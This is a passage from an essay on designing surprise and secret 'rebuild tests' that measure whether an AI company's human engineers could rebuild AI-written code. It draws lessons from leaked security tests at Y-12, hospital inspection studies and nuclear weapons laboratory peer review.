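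Witnesses had named two of the security contractor's employees, and both denied leaking anything. They said the contractor trained guards on the site's weakest points and the tests concentrated on the same points, so a guard who didn't know this might wrongly suspect a leak. This defence is plausible, and an AI company could use it too. Save-and-restore code is obviously important, so a manager who drills her staff on it in May may have inside information or may only be using common sense.

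The same site had another leak nine years later. In August 2012 an inspector riding in a guard's patrol vehicle found a copy, with answers, of the written test that a sample of guards was due to take the next day. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012) traced how it got there. The department's inspectors had emailed the test, encrypted, to people they trusted at the site so they could check that the questions were accurate. One of these people, who worked for the contractor that ran the site, forwarded it to a manager at the guards' company. The manager sent it to two officers, one of whom passed it on to the shift captains as a study aid, warning in his email that it "would not be a good idea" for a guard to have the questions in hand during an audit.

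Everyone involved said they hadn't meant to cheat, which the investigators found hard to believe. The inspectors rewrote the test, but they had discovered the leak by luck.

### How each kind of team can prepare

Original authors who know that their own component is next can prepare without a leak. They can reread the code and practice writing it from memory a few times, and the result will overstate what they know in an ordinary month. An author who had only approved an AI's changes could learn the component for the first time before the test. The company would gain an engineer who understands the code, but its records would wrongly suggest that she had understood it when she approved it.

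Managers can influence the result more easily when recent hires take the test. A manager can choose the strongest hires, have an original author coach them, or order documents written just for the test. Coaching and special documents both make a pass weak evidence about the company's usual records, though the documents are at least a lasting improvement.

A company that wants to show that public knowledge is enough can recruit outside engineers who have already built the same component for a rival. Outsiders can also study reports of earlier tests. If a report shows that three teams failed because their code retried too soon, the next team won't make that mistake. Engineers could also read a public report after a real disaster, so using one isn't exactly cheating, but the team's success would then depend on a source that exists only for components somebody has already tested.

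### Whether surprise finds more problems

If examiners give no warning, people can't prepare specially. Hospital inspectors have tried this, with mixed results.

Some hospitals do prepare for inspections. *The impact of hospital accreditation on quality measures* describes one whose performance rose steeply before an inspection, dropped immediately afterwards and then levelled off. The trend became significantly worse on 48% of the measures and better on only 4%, though the hospital kept some of the improvement.

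In Australia, Greenfield, Moldovan and colleagues studied 20 healthcare organisations and 7 general practices that had volunteered for short-notice inspections (*An empirical test of short notice surveys in two accreditation programmes*). *Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys* (Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues, 2017) summarises the study as finding that more organisations would have fallen below the required standard than at their previous inspection. That fits the idea that advance notice makes problems harder to detect, but a comparison with an earlier inspection is weaker evidence than one with a control group. Australia has since made short-notice inspections compulsory for all its hospitals. *Evaluating the Impact of Short-Notice Accreditation Assessment on Hospitals’ Patient Safety* gives 48 hours as an example of short notice.

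Ehlers and colleagues ran a randomised trial in 23 Danish public hospitals. They gave every hospital a date for a meeting with its managers and let it assume that inspectors would come in the two days before. The inspectors visited 11 hospitals on those two days and the other 12 about three months earlier. They used 113 indicators and made 16,202 usable assessments.

The hospitals performed almost equally well whether or not they expected the inspectors. They fully met the standard in 96.0% of the assessments when the inspectors came unannounced and in 96.5% when they were expected. The estimated rate was 0.6 percentage points lower for unannounced inspections, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.5 points lower to 1.3 points higher. The researchers had expected a difference of about five points, which is outside this interval.

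However, the hospitals knew that the results would stay unpublished and would not affect their accreditation. Those expecting a visit therefore had little reason to prepare, and Ehlers and colleagues acknowledge that managers there may have done nothing. The trial is good evidence that surprise adds little when little depends on the result. A rebuild test that could delay a product release would give people a much stronger reason to prepare, and the trial can't show what surprise would add to such a test.

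Surprise also can't stop people from trying harder once inspectors arrive. *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) compared admissions at 1,984 American hospitals during weeks with an unannounced inspection and in the three weeks before and after. About 7.03% of patients admitted in inspection weeks died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% in the other weeks. The adjusted difference was only 0.12 percentage points, with a confidence interval of 0.01 to 0.22, which barely excludes zero. The researchers told Miller, in *Under Scrutiny*, that greater vigilance under observation might explain it. Engineers in a surprise rebuild will also concentrate harder than usual, so even a surprise test measures what they can do when they know they're being watched.

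### Setting the test without tipping anyone off

At Y-12, the contractor that supplied the guards also helped plan the 2003 tests. In a rebuild test, nobody who belongs to a team, manages one or has a stake in its result should choose the component or write the task. Bodkin and colleagues have a similar rule for their audits, under which an auditor who contributed to the work or supervised it must withdraw.

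Complete separation is difficult because someone who knows the component has to check that the task makes sense. In 2012 the inspectors sent their test to the contractor partly because government officials often didn't know enough about guarding to review it. An AI company's examiners will have the same problem, since the people best able to check a task about save-and-restore code are usually the people who wrote that code. The examiners could ask an author who won't be tested to review the task, show it to her in person instead of emailing it, and keep her away from the teams until the test ends.

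The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has such rules for reactor operators' exams, which Bodkin and colleagues mention as a precedent for testing what people understand. People who have seen an exam sign an agreement not to train the candidates until it is over. Federal regulations also treat an exam as compromised if anyone's actions affected its fairness, or would have if undetected, regardless of intent. The same rule makes sense for rebuild tests. Investigators at Y-12 put a lot of effort into determining whether the officers had meant to cheat, though the test was useless whether or not they had.

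The examiners should copy the whole internal archive before anyone chooses a component. Hires may then read only that copy, so a colleague who learns which component was chosen can't add a missing page. A company might respond by improving its documents for every component well before the copy is made. That would be excellent, because the test is supposed to encourage this kind of general readiness.

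The examiners then draw the component at random from a published list. If the list has twelve components and managers have time to prepare a team thoroughly for only one, they will pick the right one about 8% of the time. If they can prepare for three, the chance is 25%. The examiners may want to make the most important components more likely to be drawn, but they should publish the odds and expect managers to prepare for the likeliest ones.

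They should also draw the people at random, from a staff list they copied at an unannounced time. The contractor at Y-12 adopted a similar rule after it discovered the problem with standby guards. It recorded where all the guards were at a given moment, and the exercise started with them in those positions. In a rebuild test, a fixed list keeps a manager from moving her best engineer into the eligible group the day before the draw.

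### Short notice and unfamiliar tasks

Comprehension audits strictly limit how much notice people get. The auditors study a piece of work without telling the people responsible for it, and may decide that it doesn't need an audit. If they go ahead, they must hold the meeting within a period too short for the contributors to fill serious gaps in their knowledge. Bodkin and colleagues let each company set the number of days.

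A team also can't gain by finding excuses to postpone the meeting. If it doesn't happen in time, the auditors record the result as "Unable to Assess", and the company faces the same restrictions as after a failure until the meeting takes place. When a team appeals its grade, the reviewers should rely mainly on the original meeting, since a second one would give the team more time to study.

The examiners should also vary the task, because short notice doesn't help much if everybody has seen the task before. A team that memorised the forty-second delay would pass if the test storage failed just as the company's storage once did. Suppose instead that the storage accepts writes from only 500 machines at a time, however long the others wait. The memorised delay will then fail, but engineers who understand why it exists will make the machines take turns.

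A new variant may be harder than the old one, which would make a well-prepared team look narrowly prepared. Koretz and colleagues checked for this by giving both versions of a test to people who hadn't practised for either. The examiners can do the same with engineers, and adjust for the difference if the new version proves harder.

Finally, people who have taken a test talk to their colleagues about it. In the 2003 exercise at Y-12, guards reportedly told each other after the first scenario which targets were left to attack. Teams given the same task should therefore start on the same day, and the examiners should retire the task afterwards. They can test the component again later with new people and a different variant of the task.

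### What surprise and secrecy cost

If examiners pull an engineer out for three weeks without warning, somebody has to cover that engineer's work. Ehlers and colleagues found no sign that unannounced inspections were more inconvenient for hospitals than announced ones, but the inspectors spent only two days in the wards. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot of 22 comprehension audits, with four employees at each ninety-minute meeting, would take 132 hours of staff time in meetings. A single rebuild by four people over two working weeks takes 320 hours.

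Short notice is also less effective for a rebuild than for an interview. An engineer can't study an unfamiliar component during a ninety-minute interview, but in a rebuild that lasts weeks she can spend the first few days studying whatever she is allowed to read. For recent hires and outside engineers this is part of the job, and the examiners want to know how long it takes them. For original authors it makes it harder to tell what they remembered from what they worked out again. A short interview on the first morning would record what they remembered before they had time to relearn it. Outside engineers need contracts and travel arrangements, so they will know about the test in advance, and only the choice of component can be kept from them.

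Secrecy makes the results harder to check, because outsiders who can't see the task can't tell whether it was demanding, or whether the examiners drew it at random or picked it because they expected a pass. Before the draw, the examiners can give somebody outside the company the list of components and the rules for choosing among them. They can also publish a digital fingerprint of each sealed task, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the file. After retiring a task, they can release it so that others can check how demanding it was and how it was chosen. They should also keep a log of who knew what and when. Such a log would have helped the investigators at Y-12 judge the claim that the guards' training matched the tests only by coincidence.

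Some companies will decide that a surprise test isn't worth the trouble. An announced test can still show the best a team can do. Failing one is especially worrying, because a lack of warning can't explain why engineers were unable to rebuild a component after five months of preparation.

### A schedule with a public date

Most of the disruption comes from not knowing when a test will happen, while most of the narrow preparation comes from knowing what it will be about. A company can therefore announce the date and keep the rest secret. In the following example it wants to test three teams of four recent hires for three weeks:

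| Date | What happens | Who knows what |
|---|---|---|
| 4 January | The company announces a test from 7 to 25 June and publishes the standard, a list of twelve components and the odds of each | Everyone knows the dates and the list |
| 10 May, morning | Without warning, the examiners copy the archive and the staff list | Managers learn of the freeze afterwards |
| 10 May, afternoon | The examiners draw three of the twelve components, and start writing a new variant for each | The examiners and one reviewer per component, who all sign an agreement not to coach anyone |
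| 4 June | The examiners draw twelve hires who have worked on none of the three | The hires and their managers know who is taking part, but not which component |
| 7 June | The examiners draw one of the three components, and all three teams start | Everyone taking part knows the component |
| 25 June | The test ends | The task stays secret until the examiners have finished grading |
| July | The examiners retire the task and release it with their report | Everyone can check the draw and the task |

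With five months' notice, managers can avoid scheduling a product launch in June and arrange cover for anyone the examiners might pick. The hires could be tested on any of twelve components and have only a weekend to prepare, which isn't enough time to learn much about even one. The examiners draw three components in May because a good variant takes weeks to write. If the three leak, a manager who prepares for one of them has only a one in three chance of picking the right one. The two unused variants can stay sealed for a later test.

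The most serious leak would come from a reviewer, since each reviewer knows one of the three components and works beside people who might be tested. If a reviewer reveals anything about her component before 7 June, the examiners can drop it and draw from the other two.

The same schedule would need one change if original authors take the test. Each component has its own authors, so anyone who hears on Friday whom the examiners have called will know which component will be tested. The examiners should tell authors nothing until Monday morning, and accept that one or two may be on holiday.

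## Reading the results of several teams together

If a company tests all three kinds of team on one component, the results can combine in eight ways. In the table, one team of each kind has tried to rebuild the save-and-restore code to the same standard within the same time limit. All three could use public sources. The authors could also use their memories, and the hires could also use the internal documents, but the outsiders had nothing else.

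| Authors | Hires | Outsiders | Best explanation | Strongest rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | Pass | Staff, records and public sources are each enough | The test was too easy, for instance because the cluster was too small |
| Pass | Pass | Fail | The company has private knowledge and has written it down | The outsiders were weaker engineers |
| Pass | Fail | Pass | The hires were weaker engineers | The documents are out of date and misled them |
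| Pass | Fail | Fail | Only the authors know how to do it | The authors are better engineers |
| Fail | Pass | Pass | The authors forgot or never knew, but public knowledge is enough | The authors understand the code but no longer write much by hand |
| Fail | Pass | Fail | The records contain what the authors have forgotten | The hires were the best engineers and hardly needed the records |
| Fail | Fail | Pass | Public knowledge is enough, but the company's engineers are out of practice | The outsiders had built the same thing for a rival |
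| Fail | Fail | Fail | Nobody can rebuild it in the time allowed | The task was faulty |

The last rival explanation is that the standard is wrong. The examiners can check this by putting the original code through the same test, because if the original code fails too, the standard is wrong.

### Authors pass and hires fail

If the outsiders also fail, the company should assume for now that it could not rebuild the component if the original authors left. It should immediately ask the authors to write down what they know, which is worth doing even if the hires failed for some other reason.

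To find that reason, the examiners can let the same hires send the authors written questions. If two answers are enough to get their code working, the documents probably lacked those two facts, or the hires had missed them. If the authors answer every question and the hires still can't finish, the problem is more likely skill or experience.

If the outside engineers pass and the recent hires fail, missing pages in the documents can't be the whole explanation, because the hires could have ignored the documents and worked from public sources, as the outsiders did. Either the hires were less able or the documents hindered them. For example, design notes for a storage system the company replaced two years ago could easily mislead a recent hire, but an outsider would never see them.

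### Hires pass and authors fail

It is surprising when recent hires pass and the original authors fail, but this may become common as AI writes more of the code and the "authors" only approve it. The hires had the documents and the authors didn't, so the obvious next step is to give the authors the documents too. If they then pass, they had probably just forgotten some details that the documents reminded them of, which isn't much of a problem.

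If the authors still fail, the company should think about who approves changes to the component. The people now responsible for it can't rebuild it even with the records in front of them, but the hires can, so it might be sensible to have the hires approve changes instead.

In an old organisation, readers of the records may be the only people left to test. Jennifer Roos, who leads the technical work on an AI search tool for the weapons archive at Los Alamos National Laboratory, says most of the people who created the archive's 80 years of information are no longer there.

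### Outsiders pass and both internal teams fail

The company's engineers could read everything the outsiders could, so a lack of information can't explain this result. They may have been out of practice at programming without AI. They may also have tried to recreate the original's unusual design when a conventional one would have met the standard, a mistake outsiders can't make.

The outsiders may instead have passed because they had unusual experience. If one of them wrote save-and-restore code for a rival, the examiners need to test another outside team without that background. If that team also passes, it is more likely that public sources are enough. In the meantime, the company shouldn't conclude that its documents are worthless, since nobody has tested whether better engineers could use them.

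### A hypothetical where the first reading is wrong

Suppose the authors rebuild the save-and-restore code in 12 days and pass. The hires are still working when the 15-day limit expires, and so are the outsiders. The natural reading is that the knowledge exists only in the authors' heads and the records are poor. (All the numbers here are invented.)

The examiners next look at the calibration task, an unrelated job that every team did before the rebuild. The authors took 6 days over it and the hires took 12. The examiners had let the hires continue the rebuild after the deadline, and the hires finished it on day 20. So the authors needed 2 days of rebuilding for every day of calibration, and the hires needed about 1.7. Relative to their general speed, the hires did slightly better with the documents than the authors did from memory. The records now look good, and the company's problem is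 that its hires are slow.

Both readings rest on one team of each kind, and two such teams will often get different results by chance. If 80% of author teams and 80% of hire teams would pass, one team of each would still get different results 32% of the time. The author team would be the one that passed in half of those cases.

The most useful extra team would be a second group of hires with the same documents who were about as fast as the authors at the calibration task. If the records are good, this team should need about 10 days and pass comfortably. If it also gets stuck, the records are probably at fault. Another team of authors would be much less useful, because nobody doubts that authors can rebuild the stack.

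### How the weapons laboratories combine several groups

American nuclear weapons laboratories have spent three decades giving their experts practice and checking one another's work. Los Alamos and Livermore design the explosive part of the warheads, and Sandia designs most of the rest. The United States stopped explosive tests in 1992. Until then, according to GAO, confidence in the weapons relied heavily on designers who had experience of successful tests, and new designers learned through testing.

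Congress created the Stockpile Responsiveness Program in November 2015 to keep those skills in use. The U.S. Code's *Chapter 602* requires NNSA, which runs the laboratories, to "continually exercise" everything needed to design, produce and deploy nuclear weapons, and to pass on "direct experience" from one generation of designers to the next. The earlier version of the law, the U.S. Code's *Stockpile responsiveness program*, required NNSA to demonstrate its abilities "periodically", for example with prototypes and flight tests. Congress changed that word to "continually" in the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025).

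The same act created a separate programme for new or modified weapons that should reach first production within five years. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Congress Ups Nuclear Arms Spending, Tightens Oversight*, NNSA had already set up rapid projects under the responsiveness programme. *U.S. Moves to Speed Nuclear Design, Weapon Production* (Liang, 2026) reports that NNSA now plans to merge two older programmes into one for "rapid and advanced capabilities" and has asked for $499 million to fund it, up from $305 million.

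More money for prototypes should give designers more practice, but working quickly may limit that practice. NNSA's head, Williams (2026), told Congress that the agency would become focused on production. The act requires the rapid programme to reuse existing components as much as possible, so designers may get little practice at creating new ones. Scheber (2025), who wants more prototype or new warhead programmes, similarly complains that extending the lives of old warheads exercises only a limited set of skills at a time.

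Peer review between the laboratories comes closer to a comparison of teams. Under a 2008 arrangement, the director of each design laboratory chooses questions about that laboratory's warheads. A team at the other design laboratory answers them using its own computer models and reports to that director. The law also requires each laboratory to have a "red team" that includes experts from both of the other laboratories and challenges its yearly assessment of its weapons. NNSA may also set up "dual validation teams" from the laboratory that isn't responsible for a warhead, with access to all the old test data.

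In a rebuild test, the reviewing laboratory would count as outside engineers with internal documents, though it is much more experienced than most outsiders. The laboratories have twice gone further than a review:

- In 1996 and 1997, separate teams led by Los Alamos and Livermore each assessed the whole W76 warhead, including its design and test history. The laboratories later replaced this process with smaller reviews that seemed less cumbersome.
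- In 2001 Livermore took over work on the explosive part of the W80, a warhead that Los Alamos had designed. Its team had to review the design thoroughly before refurbishing it, and the original designers then reviewed Livermore's work.

The W80 is a good model for a company that wants to know whether a component can be maintained after its authors leave, because the new team had to do real work on the warhead while the original team was still available to find mistakes.

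The main official review of these practices is the National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015), which covers the period before the responsiveness programme began. Each laboratory took part in some 800 reviews a year, about half of them purely internal. The committee judged peer review "healthy and robust" but wanted more outside reviewers at Sandia, because insiders can be too close to the work to see subtle weaknesses. For example, a British reviewer who had never worked on weapons systems found a mathematical error in a Sandia safety design that in-house reviews had missed.

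The committee looked for cases where peer review had missed a problem, but found no clear ones. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because nobody can detonate a warhead to check for problems the reviewers missed. Many of the committee's examples also came from the laboratories themselves.

The National Academies committee was much more critical of the laboratories' design skills. The laboratories had not held a full design competition since 1992, and their recent studies had stopped before anyone built a prototype. The committee recommended a series of competitions in which teams build a prototype that never enters the stockpile. It suggested holding one perhaps every five years, with a few dozen laboratory staff, so that people could learn from their mistakes. An AI company could likewise have engineers rebuild components that it never intends to use.

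The earlier Reliable Replacement Warhead competition left lasting resentment. Each team had to criticise the other's design at a large meeting with NNSA and Defense Department officials. The committee thought the teams should first have had a chance to answer technical criticism among themselves, and that NNSA should publish the requirements and selection criteria beforehand. Examiners who compare three rebuild teams could cause similar resentment if the original authors first hear about their mistakes in front of senior management.

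The laboratories also mix veterans with newcomers. John Guadagnoli, one of the Rocky Flats employees Bartman profiles, started in the plant's foundry in 1982 and now coaches new staff at Los Alamos. This is probably a good way to teach, and it fits the law's requirement for direct experience. But if a veteran and three newcomers pass a rebuild test together, the examiners can't tell whether the newcomers could have passed alone. A company can mix the two groups for training but should test them separately to measure what each group knows.

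### Which team to test first

A company that can afford only one team to begin with should choose it to suit the decision it has to make.

If a company wants to know whether it could survive the departure of key staff, it should test recent hires first, while the original authors are still there to fill any gaps the hires find. This order can also save a test. If the hires pass, the company has people who can replace the authors, and what the authors remember matters less. If the authors went first and passed, the company would still have to test the hires.

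If the company wants to know how it would cope without AI help next month, it should test the original authors first. They should be allowed to use the documents and consult one another, as they could in a real outage. Their test is the hardest to postpone. In 2015 the National Academies expected the number of designers with hands-on experience of weapons design and testing to reach zero in about a decade, after which no test could show what they had known. If the original authors pass, the result will also be useful later because it shows that the task is possible.

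Outside engineers should go first if the company has to convince other people that humans can understand its system, because a regulator may suspect that the company picked its best staff or coached them. In this case the outsiders should get the internal documents, since passing with only public sources would show just that people can build something similar. After the rebuild, they should also predict how the original behaves on inputs they haven't seen.

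A more general argument for starting with outsiders who have only public sources is that their test can reveal broader protection than any of the others, though that protection is also the slowest to use.

The arguments for testing each team rest on different assumptions about what the company will still have when it needs the rebuild. Testing the authors assumes that they will still be there, testing recent hires assumes that the records will, and only testing from public sources assumes that both could be gone. A company that can't say which loss is most likely should probably start with the hires, because authors often leave and poor documents are fairly easy to fix. But if a component's only author is about to resign, she should take the test before she leaves.

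### What one test does to the next

Each test changes what its participants know, which limits what their later tests can show. Once outside engineers have read a component's design notes, their team can no longer show whether public sources are enough to rebuild it.

Authors who spend a week answering the hires' questions are also practising for their own test, because they reread their notes and explain the storage collapse several times. They might then pass a test they would have failed a month earlier.

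The National Academies' committee noticed something similar in peer review of warhead designs. It thought that preparing for a review might be more valuable than the review itself, because expert designers are more likely than their reviewers to find mistakes in their own work as they recalculate everything. That helps make a warhead safe, but in a rebuild test, authors who have just prepared an explanation for someone else will look as if they had known the material all along.

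Medical researchers often deal with order effects by giving each patient two treatments, with half the patients getting them in each order and a break in between for the first treatment to wear off. This wouldn't work well here because engineers who have spent weeks on a rebuild won't forget it quickly.

The simplest solution is to start all the teams on the same day and keep them apart. If the company can't spare that many people at once, this order does the least damage:

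1. The examiners copy the archive.
2. The authors rebuild the component from memory.
3. The hires rebuild it from the copied documents, without talking to the authors.
4. If the hires get stuck, they may question the authors.

Outsiders who have only public sources can take the test at any point, as long as nobody tells them what happened to the other teams.

The order still has a drawback, because by the fourth step the authors have just rebuilt the component themselves and will teach it better than they would in an ordinary month. The examiners will therefore tend to overestimate how much the authors could help a successor who called them without warning.
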